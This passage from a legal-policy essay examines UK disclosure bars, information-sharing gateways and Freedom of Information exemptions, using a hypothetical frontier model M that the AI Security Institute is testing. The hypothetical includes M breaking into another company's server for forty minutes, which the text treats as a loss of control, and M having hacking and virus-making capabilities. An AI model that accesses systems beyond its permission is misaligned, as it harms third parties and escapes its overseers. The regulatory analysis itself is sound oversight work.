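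The disadvantage of Part 9 is that it protects businesses and individuals, while information about frontier models can also endanger the public. The attack log in M's file is dangerous whatever happens to the developer. If the developer ceased to exist, the bar would no longer protect information that concerned only the developer, even if water companies were still using the vulnerable controllers. The bar would still cover an existing company's filter settings ten years after it had stopped using them. Part 9 addresses public safety mostly through the "sensitive information" consideration, which an authority has to take into account but doesn't have to follow.

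Parliament could instead write a separate bar into the AI Act that protects dangerous technical information for as long as it stays dangerous, and commercial information for a fixed period. This would take longer and produce more arguments in committee. Courts would also have to interpret an unfamiliar text, whereas regulators and companies have worked with Part 9 for two decades. I think the mismatch in duration is serious enough to justify the extra work, at least for items like the attack log.

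### Three other bars

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, supervise banks and other financial firms. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 covers information about anyone's business or other affairs that these regulators receive for their functions under the Act. Disclosure requires the consent of the person who supplied the information and, if different, the person it concerns. This restriction applies whether or not the regulator compelled anyone to provide the information, and it has no end date.

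Section 348 also expressly binds current and former employees, contractors, outside experts, and anyone who gets the information from them "directly or indirectly", which would include a newspaper. It is less clear whether Part 9 binds a newspaper, because the explanatory notes describe section 237 as a restriction on disclosure by a public authority. A section like 348 would also partly address the problem of the tester who joins a rival laboratory. He would commit an offence if he told his new colleagues M's filter threshold, though perhaps not if he used what he remembered without telling anyone.

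The financial regulators can publish a summary if nobody could work out from it any information about a particular person or company. This exemption is useful to them because they regulate thousands of firms. An AI regulator would oversee perhaps half a dozen developers, which would make each one easier to identify. If it reported that one of the four models it had tested that autumn could break into industrial controllers, journalists would probably settle on one by the end of the day.

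Ofcom's bar is in section 393 of the Communications Act 2003, and since October 2023 it has also covered information that Ofcom obtains through its powers under the Online Safety Act 2023. It protects information about a particular business "obtained in exercise of a power" under the listed Acts, so information that a company volunteers seems to fall outside it. The explanatory notes to the Communications Act confirm that the bar lasts while the business is still operating, whereas Part 9 requires only that the undertaking still exists. If a technology company closed its AI laboratory but went on selling cloud computing, section 393 might stop protecting the laboratory's information, while Part 9 would continue to protect it.

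Section 28 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is the oldest of the four. In outline, it forbids disclosing information that people had to supply under the Act unless the supplier consents or the information is released in a form that doesn't identify whom it concerns. A separate rule covers what inspectors learn on their visits, including trade secrets. Inspectors must also give workers factual information about dangers at their workplace when the workers need it. None of the other three has quite the same duty to warn the people at risk, and an AI Act could usefully borrow it for the water companies. Drafters would need to work from the current text, because later amendments have relaxed parts of section 28.

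| Bar | What it covers | How the body got it | How long it lasts | Do anonymised summaries escape? | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 9 (the CMA and others) | Information about an individual's affairs or an undertaking's business | Through a listed function, whether or not the body demanded it | The individual's lifetime, or as long as the undertaking exists | No express exemption | Two years in prison |
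| Section 348 (financial regulators) | Information about anybody's business or other affairs | Received for functions under the Act, whether or not the body demanded it | No end date | Yes, if nobody can identify the person from the summary | Two years in prison |
| Section 393 (Ofcom) | Information about a particular business | By using a statutory power | As long as the business operates | No express exemption, though an industry total may not be about "a particular business" | Two years in prison |
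| Section 28 (health and safety) | Information that people had to supply, and what inspectors learn | Through legal requirements and inspectors' powers | No end date | Yes, for information that people had to supply | Two years in prison |

The financial regulators and Ofcom also have some competition functions, and Part 9 covers the information they get through them. An FCA employee may therefore have two files about the same bank, each subject to a different bar on disclosure.

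### M's file under two of the bars

Suppose Parliament gave AISI a statutory testing function and listed it in Schedule 14. Suppose also that the developer supplied the release date, the safeguard settings and its own test results voluntarily, as it does now, but reported the break-in because the new Act required it to.

Part 9 would cover all four pieces of information. The release date would stay secret until the developer announced it, and the score of 22 would stay secret until the developer published it or agreed that AISI could. The settings would stay secret for as long as the company existed. The incident report concerns two businesses, so AISI would need the consent of both the developer and the server's owner to publish it. AISI would also need the developer's consent, or a suitable gateway, before it could tell the server's owner about the break-in.

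The attack log concerns the developer and the company that makes the water controllers. If Part 9 covered the log, both companies would have to agree before AISI could publish it by consent. A veto is welcome here, but the companies have no particular reason to use it in the public's interest. If both agreed, AISI would still have to consider the public interest under section 244, but it could then decide to publish.

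If Parliament copied section 393 instead, the bar would not cover the release date, settings and test results, because the developer volunteered them and AISI had not used a power to get them. The developer would again have to rely on its agreement and the law of confidence. Its lawyers would probably advise it to hand over nothing until it received a formal demand. The incident report is a borderline case because the developer sent it under a duty in the Act, and a court might not accept that AISI had "obtained" it by exercising a power.

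Section 393 is more permissive about publication because it does not limit what Ofcom may include in a report made under the Acts it covers. If AISI had the same exemption, it could publish a report on M that included the developer's score, even if it had used its powers to get that score. To challenge publication, the developer would then have to persuade a judge that it was unlawful for some other reason.

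### Results that the body produces itself

AISI produced the score of 37 and the attack log itself, which complicates the statutory bars as well as a claim for breach of confidence. The wording of the bars suggests that they protect information that an authority gets from someone else, whereas AISI's tester got the score by counting successful attacks. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act covers information that "comes to" the authority, which the explanatory notes on section 238 paraphrase as information that the authority has "obtained". Section 348 covers information that the regulator "received", and requires the consent of "the person from whom the primary recipient obtained the information".

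M's developer would answer that much of the raw material came from outside AISI. M runs on the developer's computers, and every command it wrote in the tests reached AISI from there. The log is largely a record of those commands, and the score is a count of the ones that worked. If the bar protected the commands but not the count, AISI could publish an exact summary of barred information because its own staff had done the counting. The developer could also argue that Part 9 can apply to information that has no supplier, because section 239 requires a supplier's consent only "if" somebody supplied the information, and separately requires the consent of the business concerned. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the "if" may be there only for anonymous or stolen documents.

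A court would probably treat the log as barred information under Part 9, since publishing it would reveal M's output line by line. It could decide either way on the score of 37. AISI's general opinion that M is too dangerous to release seems least like information it received from the developer, unless the published reasons revealed the details.

The answer may also depend on who does the testing. If AISI hired a contractor to run the exercises and got back a score of 37, AISI would have received the number from somebody else. Financial regulators often obtain reports on firms from outside experts, and one such report, on the bank RBS, led to a dispute with MPs over publication. Under the Business and Trade Committee's plan, a separate regulator would likewise receive AISI's score in connection with its functions, so a bar modelled on Part 9 would cover the regulator's copy. Unless the bar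 also covered AISI's functions, a regulator's employee could go to prison for disclosing a number that AISI was free to publish. Once AISI had lawfully published the score, the regulator could discuss it too.

Parliament could avoid some of this by requiring the developer to produce the results. The CMA can order petrol companies to "obtain or generate" information. An AI regulator with a similar power could order M's developer to run AISI's exercises and report the score, which would then plainly have come from outside. But the state would have to trust the developer to run the exercises properly and keep them secret.

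It would be simpler for the Act to apply the bar to information that the body "obtains or generates". That would settle whether the bar covers the attack log. It would also prevent the body from publishing its own score for M without the developer's consent, so the Act would need a power to publish findings.

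## Passing information to other bodies at home and abroad

Most of the people who need part of M's file don't need it published. The water companies want the attack log and the owner of the server wants the incident report, and both would be worse off if everybody could read those documents. Gateways allow selective disclosure.

### The parts of a gateway

Every gateway sets out which body can share the information (the holder), who can receive it and for what purpose. The recipient can be one named body, a class of bodies or "any person". Sending the same document to the same people can be lawful for one purpose and a crime for another. For example, a gateway for criminal investigations would let a regulator send M's incident report to a police force investigating the break-in, but not send it to help the force choose an AI supplier.

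Some gateways require disclosure, but most only permit it. An official with a permissive gateway breaks no rule by leaving the attack log unshared while the water companies go on using vulnerable controllers.

The other parts bind the recipient. A limit on use stops the police from reading the report for one purpose and acting on it for another, and a limit on onward disclosure stops them from passing it to somebody else. Without the second limit, the regulator could sensibly share a secret with the Environment Agency, and the agency could sensibly share it with a contractor, which might then be hacked.

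Lawyers also check which restrictions a gateway removes. Some gateways provide that a disclosure breaches no duty of confidence. Without such a provision, a public body may avoid the statutory bar on disclosure but still have to persuade a court that the statutory permission defeats the developer's claim for breach of confidence.

### The Enterprise Act gateways

Sections 240 to 243 of the Enterprise Act 2002 contain the main exceptions to the bar on disclosure in Part 9. Section 240 allows disclosures required by obligations that began as EU law and remain in force in Britain.

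Section 241 contains the main powers to pass information on. The first subsection lets an authority disclose information to help it carry out its own functions. For example, the CMA can show a company's sales forecasts to an economist it has hired. If the authority doesn't make the information public, the recipient may pass it on only with the authority's agreement and for the same purpose. The third subsection lets the authority disclose information to help someone else carry out functions under the Enterprise Act, a law listed in Schedule 15 or regulations that ministers have specified. The recipient may use the information only for functions of that kind.

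Section 241A allows disclosure for civil claims, but only for types of information and proceedings that ministers have prescribed. If Part 9 covered M's incident report, the owner of the server could not rely on section 241A to get it for a lawsuit against the developer.

Section 242 allows an authority to disclose information to any person in connection with a criminal investigation or prosecution in the UK, including a decision about whether to start one. The authority must be satisfied that the disclosure is proportionate to what it is trying to achieve.

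In its original form, section 243 let a British authority disclose information to help a foreign authority investigate crimes or enforce similar laws. The British authority had to consider whether the matter was serious enough and whether the foreign country protected people against self-incrimination and protected personal data. It could also forbid the foreign authority to pass the information on without British agreement. The gateway excluded information from merger and market investigations. Parliament replaced this gateway in 2024, so the original text is now useful mainly as a model. Under any version, a British criminal penalty would mean little to an official in Washington or Canberra, so the practical sanction for breaking a promise is that Britain shares less next time.

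### How HMRC uses the gateway

His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, publishes the instructions its staff follow when they use section 241. Under *IDG55210*, a page of its internal manual, staff may send information that HMRC collects under customs and VAT law to anyone with functions under a Schedule 15 law, whether or not the recipient has asked for it.

Before sending anything, HMRC staff must identify the function the recipient is carrying out and its legal basis, and ask the recipient if they are in doubt. They must also confirm that HMRC obtained the information through its customs or VAT work, and that it concerns a living person or an existing business. An insolvent company counts as existing, but one struck off the register does not. Afterwards, staff record what they disclosed, to whom, for what purpose and under which law, along with their reasoning on the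 three considerations in section 244.

HMRC's page forbids staff to disclose information if that might significantly harm a business's legitimate interests, whereas section 244 makes such harm only one consideration. Perhaps somebody at HMRC simplified the section for people who handle requests in a hurry. Staff who follow the page may withhold information they could lawfully disclose, and an AI regulator's manual could easily have the same effect. An official at such a regulator who wanted to warn water companies about M would read that he mustn't harm the developer, and would not send the warning.

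HMRC's *IDG55220* lists an odd mix of possible recipients, including the gunmakers' company that tests gun barrels in London, the offices that hallmark silver, and the Horserace Betting Levy Board. It also lists the National Rivers Authority, which ceased to exist in 1996, so HMRC is right to make its staff check functions rather than names. No AI body appears on the list, but the entry for the Water Industry Act 1991 includes the water companies. If Part 9 covered M's attack log, the holder could probably send it to them under section 241, as long as the purpose was to help them with their functions under the 1991 Act.

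According to HMRC's *IDG53420*, the gateway also lets staff in the relevant teams send the CMA or Trading Standards any information obtained under the customs or VAT Acts, to help either body carry out its functions. This could include the VAT records of M's developer.

### Takeovers and personal data

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine takeovers that might threaten national security, and block them if necessary. Under the section 54 gateway, public authorities may give the Secretary of State information for this work, and the Secretary of State may pass information to authorities in Britain and abroad for certain purposes, including the protection of national security. If a foreign investor tried to buy M's developer, the officials examining the deal would want AISI's opinion of M, and section 54 would help them get it. The gateway is no use for an ordinary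 safety warning, because it depends on the takeover powers.

Under section 55, as under most modern gateways, a power to disclose does not authorise a disclosure that would break data protection law, although officials may take the power into account when deciding whether a disclosure would do so. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act has a similar rule. M's file contains little personal data, but the incident report probably names the engineers on duty, and the log of what M did on the other company's server may include customers' records. An official would normally remove the names and send the rest, and UK data protection law would rarely stop an urgent warning.

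### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Regulation 6 of the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which cover the security of essential services, already allows the regulators that enforce them to share information with each other, with law enforcement and with GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Sharing must be necessary for the Regulations, for national security or for dealing with crime, and the regulator may share only what is relevant and proportionate. The recipient may not pass the information on for another purpose unless the regulator agrees.

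The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would amend these Regulations. According to the government's factsheet *Summary of the Bill*, they cover only energy, transport and other essential services, along with some digital services. The Bill would add data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. In its guide *The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the defence contractor QinetiQ expects regulators to be able to share information across regimes. The guide also describes a two-stage reporting timetable, with a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72.

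Under the government's *Incident reporting* factsheet, digital and managed service providers would report incidents to the Information Commission, the data protection regulator. They would then have to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed, and tell them what happened and why they may be affected. Because the company would have this duty, nobody in government would need a gateway to warn those customers. If the server that M broke into belonged to one of these providers, its affected customers would hear about the incident even if M's developer said nothing.

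Ministers decided in autumn 2026 that the Bill should also deal with AI agents. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told the Commons on 12 October that the government would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services, and would set up a specialist capability for major incidents involving agents. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

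Press accounts of the amendment differ on its scope. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the new clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a much narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller is the chief technology officer of a company that monitors AI agents, and he wanted the clause to go further. He reported that when Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

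The phrase Miller quoted supports the narrower reading of what triggers the power. Smith may still be right about what the government could do once it is triggered, and the promised secondary legislation could widen or narrow either the trigger or what the government could then do. M's forty minutes on another company's server look like a loss of control, but the biological or hacking abilities that AISI finds in a deliberate test do not. On the narrow reading, the clause would therefore help the state investigate item 6 of the file but would not help with items 2 to 5.

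Smith also argued that if an energy company or a data centre used a model, the Bill could treat the developer as a "critical supplier". Regulators would have to designate suppliers first, and QinetiQ says a supplier could make representations and appeal. The government's examples are more ordinary companies that supply diagnostics to the NHS or chemicals to water companies, according to *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith. An AI developer might qualify if a hospital came to depend on its model. But no hospital depends on a model before its release, so this route would be unlikely to give anybody M's file during the eight weeks when it matters most.

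The Bill would also let ministers give directions on national security grounds, and MPs have argued about whether Parliament could scrutinise secret directions (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026).

Many regulators would hold the resulting information. An amendment to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed in the Lords and published by UK Parliament, would have replaced them with a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which would have had to maintain arrangements for cooperating with the NCSC and the Information Commission. A single regulator would need fewer gateways for sharing information, but thieves would also be able to find that information in one place.

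The Bill passed the Commons on 16 June 2026 and finished its Lords committee stage on 3 September. The Lords then added the AI clause, and MPs had debated the Bill again by the end of November. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the Bill "upcoming" on 1 December, so it had probably not become law by then.

### Sharing with CAISI and other foreign institutes

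AISI's closest foreign counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce that was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The two institutes agreed to work together in April 2024, and later that year they jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) reported that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The press release did not explain what the work involved, or whether either institute may pass on the other's findings.

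Sharing information with CAISI is easier when it tests M jointly with AISI, because the developer has agreed to both testers. It is harder if AISI tests M alone and wants to pass information to CAISI afterwards. No Act gives AISI a gateway for this, so it depends on the testing agreement or the developer's consent. One advantage of sharing with the United States is that the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for US officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, so a CAISI employee who leaked M's filter settings could face prosecution.

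The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may limit sharing abroad. Telecompaper reports that the government wants to restrict it to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That would include the United States, where CAISI is based, but exclude Japan, South Korea and Singapore, whose AI safety institutes have worked with AISI in an international network. The restriction would apply to information shared under the Bill, so it would not directly bind AISI's own testing work. Still, it shows which governments ministers trust with security information, and it is in tension with Burnham's promise, reported by 10 Downing Street, to open up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. He can keep both commitments if AISI shares methods and training widely but shares findings about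 particular models only within the smaller group.

Some of what AISI holds may also have come from an ally. Governments normally share classified material on condition that the recipient asks before passing it on. If AISI had used American intelligence to design an exercise, it might need the US government's permission to send the resulting log to a British regulator.

### A biological finding about M

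Suppose that in the third week AISI's testers find that M, with its filters off, can guide a person with ordinary laboratory training through most of the work of making a dangerous virus. The release is five weeks away. AISI has told the developer, which has promised to improve the filters. AISI thinks others ought to know too.

The NCSC, as part of GCHQ, is the easiest body for AISI to tell. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets any person disclose information to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ for the purposes of their functions, and provides that the disclosure breaches no duty of confidence or other restriction. AISI therefore needs nobody's consent, whatever its agreement with the developer says. The NCSC could help prevent the theft of M, but MI5 would be the better recipient for information about the biological threat. Section 19 also lets an agency use information obtained for one function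 in any of its others. GCHQ spies on foreign communications as well as defending British ones, so a developer may not want a safety finding, or a weakness in M's filters, to reach GCHQ's intelligence staff.

AISI has no equivalent gateway to the police, so it would have to rely on consent, the terms of the agreement or the public interest defence. The police could do little at this point, since there is no suspect and it isn't a crime for a model to be able to explain how to make a virus. A one-page warning without the technical detail would be enough to tell them what to look for on a suspect's computer after M goes on sale.

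The obvious sector regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. AISI would again need consent or a public interest justification to share information with it. The information might also be less well protected once HSE held it, because the ban on disclosure in section 28 of the Health and Safety at Work Act mainly covers information that people were required to supply, and AISI would have supplied it voluntarily.

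CAISI would have the strongest technical reason to see the full log, since it could repeat the test. AISI's quickest lawful route would be to ask the developer either to tell CAISI directly or to consent to AISI doing so. If the developer refused, AISI could rely only on the public interest defence.

The table compares this with what would apply if Parliament had given AISI statutory functions and brought it under Part 9. The comparison assumes that Part 9 would cover AISI's own findings, which is uncertain.

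| Recipient | Now | If Part 9 covered AISI |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC | Yes, under section 19 of the 2008 Act | The same, and perhaps also under section 241, to help AISI's own functions |
| Police | With consent, under the agreement or in the public interest | Under section 242 if there is an investigation, or a decision about starting one; otherwise section 241, if the warning helps AISI's own functions |
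| Health and Safety Executive | With consent, under the agreement or in the public interest | Under section 241, because Schedule 15 covers health and safety law |
| CAISI | With consent, under the agreement or in the public interest | Not under the original section 243, because CAISI tests models and enforces nothing; AISI might argue that telling CAISI helps its own functions |

Part 9 would make the domestic disclosures safer for officials but would do less for the foreign one. It was written with fraud and price-fixing in mind, where the recipient is usually another enforcer and the harm has usually started. With M, AISI would be warning about something nobody has done yet. Much would depend on how Parliament worded AISI's functions. If the Act gave it the function of "reducing serious risks from AI", section 241(1) would cover nearly every useful warning. If its only function were to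 "test models", an official would have to explain how telling the police helps with testing.

Even with a gateway, the sender would still have to decide how much to send. The police need a warning, while CAISI needs the method. Each extra copy of the full log increases the risk of theft, and this log contains instructions for making a virus.

### A channel or a firewall between AISI and a regulator

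The Business and Trade Committee's plan for a separate regulator needs a way for that body and AISI to share information. Some people who care about AI safety might prefer to bar such sharing, so that AISI could keep testing models as a scientific partner and the regulator would have to gather its own evidence.

The first argument for a channel is time. M's release is five weeks away, and a regulator starting from nothing would need access to the model, qualified testers and several weeks of testing to find out what AISI already knows. Few people in Britain can do this work, and AISI employs many of them. The political risk is also serious. If M helped somebody make a virus, no minister would want to explain to an inquiry that one public body had known about the danger while another approved the launch.

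The argument for a firewall is that it encourages candour. An engineer who knows that the regulator will read AISI's notes may say only what the lawyers have approved. American aviation has applied this reasoning since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which was a good choice because it can't revoke their licences. NASA removes the pilots' names, and the aviation regulator has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

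The comparison with aviation is limited. Because there are thousands of pilots, removing the name from a report protects its author, and others can still learn from it. Removing a frontier developer's name would protect nobody, because there are so few of them. Pilots also mostly report things that have already happened, while AISI's finding about M concerns a product that is about to go on sale.

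The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates failures of care in England, may be a better precedent. The Health and Care Act 2022 forbids it to disclose the material it gathers, even to other regulators, so that doctors and nurses will speak openly. But when there is a serious and continuing risk to the safety of patients or the public, it may give someone who can deal with the risk the information needed to do so.

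Under that rule, AISI would keep the engineers' conversations and early guesses about M to itself, but would give the regulator the biological finding and the score of 37. The regulator could then demand the settings directly from the developer. The developer would lose some protection, but it would know in advance which kinds of finding AISI would pass on, and it would still have a reason to be candid about everything else.

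The case for the firewall also looks weaker if Parliament gives the regulator its own power of access, as the committee proposes. A developer that has to open its model to the regulator gains little by hiding things from AISI. It could still be guarded about what its engineers suspect but haven't written down, because a power to demand documents wouldn't cover that. So there is a reasonable case for protecting conversations with engineers, but a poor one for protecting test results that show a serious danger to the public.

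## Freedom of Information requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can request information from a public authority without giving a reason. An authority that releases information to one person must be willing to release it to everybody, whereas officials using a gateway choose who sees a document.

Suppose a journalist hears a rumour about M in the third week of AISI's testing, five weeks before the launch. She emails the government and asks for everything AISI holds on M.

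### The right department and the information it holds

The Act applies to the authorities in its Schedule 1, which includes government departments as a class. AISI is not an authority in its own right, so the journalist is in effect asking its department, the Cabinet Office. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* of 22 July 2026, AISI and AI strategy moved there rather than to the new business and science department. The footer of AISI's website was out of date.

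Under the Act, the Cabinet Office holds whatever AISI keeps for its own purposes and whatever others keep on AISI's behalf. That includes a contractor's results from any hacking exercises it ran for AISI. M and the developer's internal emails stay on the developer's computers, so the Act doesn't cover them. GCHQ is not an authority under the Act, so nobody can use the Act to ask the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, for its copy of the attack log.

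A department may refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £600, or 24 hours of staff time. A journalist would therefore do better to ask for something narrow, such as the total score from AISI's hacking exercises, than for "everything". The department has 20 working days to reply, or longer if it needs to weigh the public interest.

Refusing to release information could itself reveal a secret. If the Cabinet Office replies that it holds a file on M but won't release it, it has confirmed that M exists and that AISI is testing it. The Act therefore lets an authority refuse to say whether it holds information if answering would cause the harm that an exemption is meant to prevent. Ministers take the same approach in Parliament. When an MP asked which developers had given AISI early access to their models, Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government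 does not give "a running commentary on models being tested".

Officials have to give the same "neither confirm nor deny" answer every time, even when AISI has never heard of the model. Otherwise a journalist who hears "we hold nothing" about one model and gets no answer about another will infer that AISI holds information about the second.

A public body that wants to refuse to confirm or deny that it holds information has to do so from the start. In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research, asked how HMRC's compliance staff used large language models such as ChatGPT. According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025), HMRC confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it, arguing that disclosure would prejudice tax collection. It then refused to confirm or deny whether it held any. In *Thomas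 Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal ordered HMRC to answer each part of the request, and either supply the information or explain its refusal properly. The tribunal thought the harm was speculative and the case for transparency about a tax authority's use of AI was much stronger.

### Information that the developer supplied

Section 41 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts information that the authority obtained from another person, if releasing it to the public would be a breach of confidence for which somebody could sue. The exemption is absolute, but the public interest still matters because a court would have to consider the public interest defence. Under a qualified exemption, the department must show that the public interest favours secrecy, and it must disclose if the two sides are equal. Under section 41, it can withhold the information unless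 there is a good enough public interest reason to breach the confidence.

M's filter settings are the easiest item to decide, because the developer supplied them in confidence and no court would let an official publish them. The developer also supplied its own score of 22 in confidence, and no customer is relying on that score before the launch. After the launch, the journalist could argue that companies are buying M based on a figure that AISI's tests contradict. Roughly the same argument succeeded in the breathalyser case.

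The incident report is a difficult case because the server's owner has the best claim to it but cannot use the Act to get it privately. Releasing it to him would also make it available to anyone who might want to exploit the same vulnerability.

The department can also rely on section 43, which exempts trade secrets and information whose disclosure would, or would be likely to, prejudice anyone's commercial interests. Both parts are subject to the public interest test. The phrase "would, or would be likely to" appears in several exemptions. In a case about a consumer code for renewable energy, the First-tier Tribunal (2013) interpreted "would" as more likely than not and "would be likely" as a very significant and weighty chance. The harm has to be real and substantial.

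A department can't meet that standard by guessing at a company's concerns. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), the Information Tribunal, which heard these appeals until 2010, rejected a council's speculation about how disclosure would harm Ryanair because the council had no evidence from Ryanair itself. A letter from the company isn't always enough either. In the renewable energy case, the OFT relied on a letter from the chief executive of the body that ran the code, but the tribunal found the views in it "unimpressive" because the body had almost no competitors to lose business to. M's developer has many competitors, so its evidence would probably be stronger.

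The Act gives the developer no right to be consulted, though the official code of practice recommends consultation. Most testing agreements probably require AISI to consult the developer.

### Information that AISI produced

In *Derry City Council*, somebody asked for the terms on which Ryanair used the council's airport, and the council said that they were confidential. The tribunal held that the section 41 exemption couldn't apply, because both sides agree a concluded contract and neither has "obtained" it from the other.

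If an agreement with a company is not information obtained from that company, a score that AISI's own testers worked out is unlikely to be either. The argument that M's output came from the developer's machines has some force for the attack log, but much less for a total of 37. So section 41 probably protects the developer's number but not AISI's, even though both measure the same model.

The Home Office tested AI tools for processing asylum applications and refused to release information about the evaluation. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld the refusal under section 41 and the policy exemption in section 35. A government evaluation can therefore contain information that somebody supplied in confidence, but this doesn't make the evaluators' own conclusions confidential under section 41.

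Section 41 covers information obtained from any other person, "including another public authority". This has an odd result if AISI shares its score of 37 with a separate AI regulator. The regulator's copy could be exempt if the developer had a good claim for breach of confidence, so the journalist should ask AISI for the score.

*Derry City Council* also affects the unpublished testing agreements. Their terms are not information obtained from the developer, so the Cabinet Office couldn't use section 41 to withhold the clause that says whether AISI may publish without permission. It could redact a technical schedule that the developer had supplied, a possibility the tribunal left open. To withhold the rest, it would need section 43 and would have to explain how disclosing whether a company can veto AISI's reports would harm that company. It might say that the next developer would demand the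 same terms. That is a fair point, but it concerns AISI's bargaining position more than anyone's trade. A request for these clauses might therefore succeed even though a request for M's file would fail.

AISI has better exemptions for its unfinished work. Section 22A covers information from a research programme that is continuing with a view to the publication of a report, whether or not the report will include that information. The department must show that early disclosure would, or would be likely to, prejudice the programme, an individual taking part in it, or the authority's own interests. If AISI plans to publish a paper on M at launch, it can therefore withhold the 37 until then. If AISI doesn't plan to publish anything, section 22A doesn't apply.

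A related exemption, section 22, covers information that the authority intends to publish, if it is reasonable to wait. The Department for Work and Pensions used it to refuse to release a list of AI tools because it planned to put them on the government's public register of algorithms. The ICO (2025) rejected that reason and ordered the department to disclose the list within 30 days, apart from tools that were already public.

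Regulators can also use section 31, the law enforcement exemption, which protects a body's work in finding out whether regulatory action would be justified. The First-tier Tribunal read this narrowly, to mean a fairly formal process such as deciding whether to impose a penalty. AISI can't impose penalties, so this part of section 31 is little use to it. A regulator deciding whether to delay M's launch would have a much stronger claim to the exemption.

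### Danger, security and foreign governments

Sections 38 and 31 suit the attack log better than section 43 does, because the danger of releasing it is not commercial. Section 38 covers disclosures that would, or would be likely to, endanger anyone's health or safety, and section 31 covers harm to the prevention of crime. Both are qualified exemptions, but it is hard to see how publishing instructions for breaking into a water company would be in the public interest.

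Section 24 exempts information when the exemption is required to safeguard national security, and is also qualified. It would cover AISI's exercises, and a department can use it for part of a document. DSIT at first refused to release any of a report on another subject, but during the investigation it released the report with some passages blacked out. The ICO (2025) agreed that section 24 covered those passages. Applied to M, this suggests that the Cabinet Office should withhold the exercises and consider the total separately.

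Even the titles of documents can reveal too much. In a 2026 case published by Open Court Data, someone requested a list of reports by a Home Office analysis unit. The Commissioner argued that the titles would show the full extent and capability of the unit's work, and he conceded only the few that the Home Office had already released in 2019. A list of AISI's exercises would pose a similar problem, because it would show an attacker which kinds of attack the state worries about and, by omission, which it has not considered.

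Section 23 is an absolute exemption for information that the security bodies supplied, directly or indirectly, or that relates to them. These bodies include GCHQ, which the National Cyber Security Centre is part of. If the centre helped to design the water controller exercise, its contribution is exempt without a public interest test. AISI's correspondence with the centre about M would be exempt too. Sending the centre a copy of the log probably doesn't make the log exempt, although "relates to" is broad enough for a department to argue that it does.

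Section 27 covers information whose disclosure would prejudice Britain's relations with another country, and confidential information obtained from a foreign government. If CAISI tested M alongside AISI and supplied its own scores, the Cabinet Office could withhold those scores for as long as the US government expected it to. AISI's scores wouldn't have come from a foreign government, so the department would have to argue that publishing them would annoy the US government enough to damage cooperation. That is plausible while the United States is restricting access to some models.

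Departments usually cite several of these exemptions together. In a 2025 case about trade papers, the Supreme Court held by a majority that when several qualified exemptions cover the same information, the public interests behind them can be added up. The commercial, diplomatic and security arguments against releasing AISI's score might therefore together justify withholding it, even if none would be enough alone.

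### Advice to ministers

Section 35 exempts information held by a department that relates to the formulation or development of government policy. A memo in which AISI tells ministers that M shows the need for a new law would qualify. The department doesn't have to show harm, but it must weigh the public interest, which usually favours disclosure more as time passes after the decision. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office may make section 35 easier to claim, because its testers now belong to the same department as the officials who work on AI strategy. But a score doesn't relate to policy merely because a policy official has read it. Once ministers have made the decision, the section stops covering statistics that informed it.

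Where section 35 doesn't apply, section 36 protects candid advice and discussion, but a minister must first give a reasonable opinion that disclosure would, or would be likely to, inhibit them. The timing of the opinion matters. In a dispute between Ryanair and the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the CMA's predecessor, the tribunal was not satisfied by an opinion because of when the OFT obtained it, according to *Update on recent Tribunal decisions part 4*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon. Statistical information needs no ministerial opinion, but the department then has to prove the harm before the tribunal in the ordinary way.

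Ministers can still publish information that these exemptions cover. The letter that AISI's directors sent the Prime Minister in November 2026 contained the sort of candid advice that section 36 protects, and 10 Downing Street said that he asked AISI to publish it.

The table gives the likely result for each item in M's file, assuming AISI publishes a short report on M at launch. No tribunal has considered a file like M's.

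| Item | Request five weeks before launch | Request six months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence and release date | Refusal to confirm or deny (section 43) | Already public |
| 2. Safeguard settings | Withheld (sections 31, 41 and 43) | Withheld while M still uses them, and probably for longer |
| 3. Developer's test results | Withheld (section 41) | Uncertain; depends on the public interest defence |
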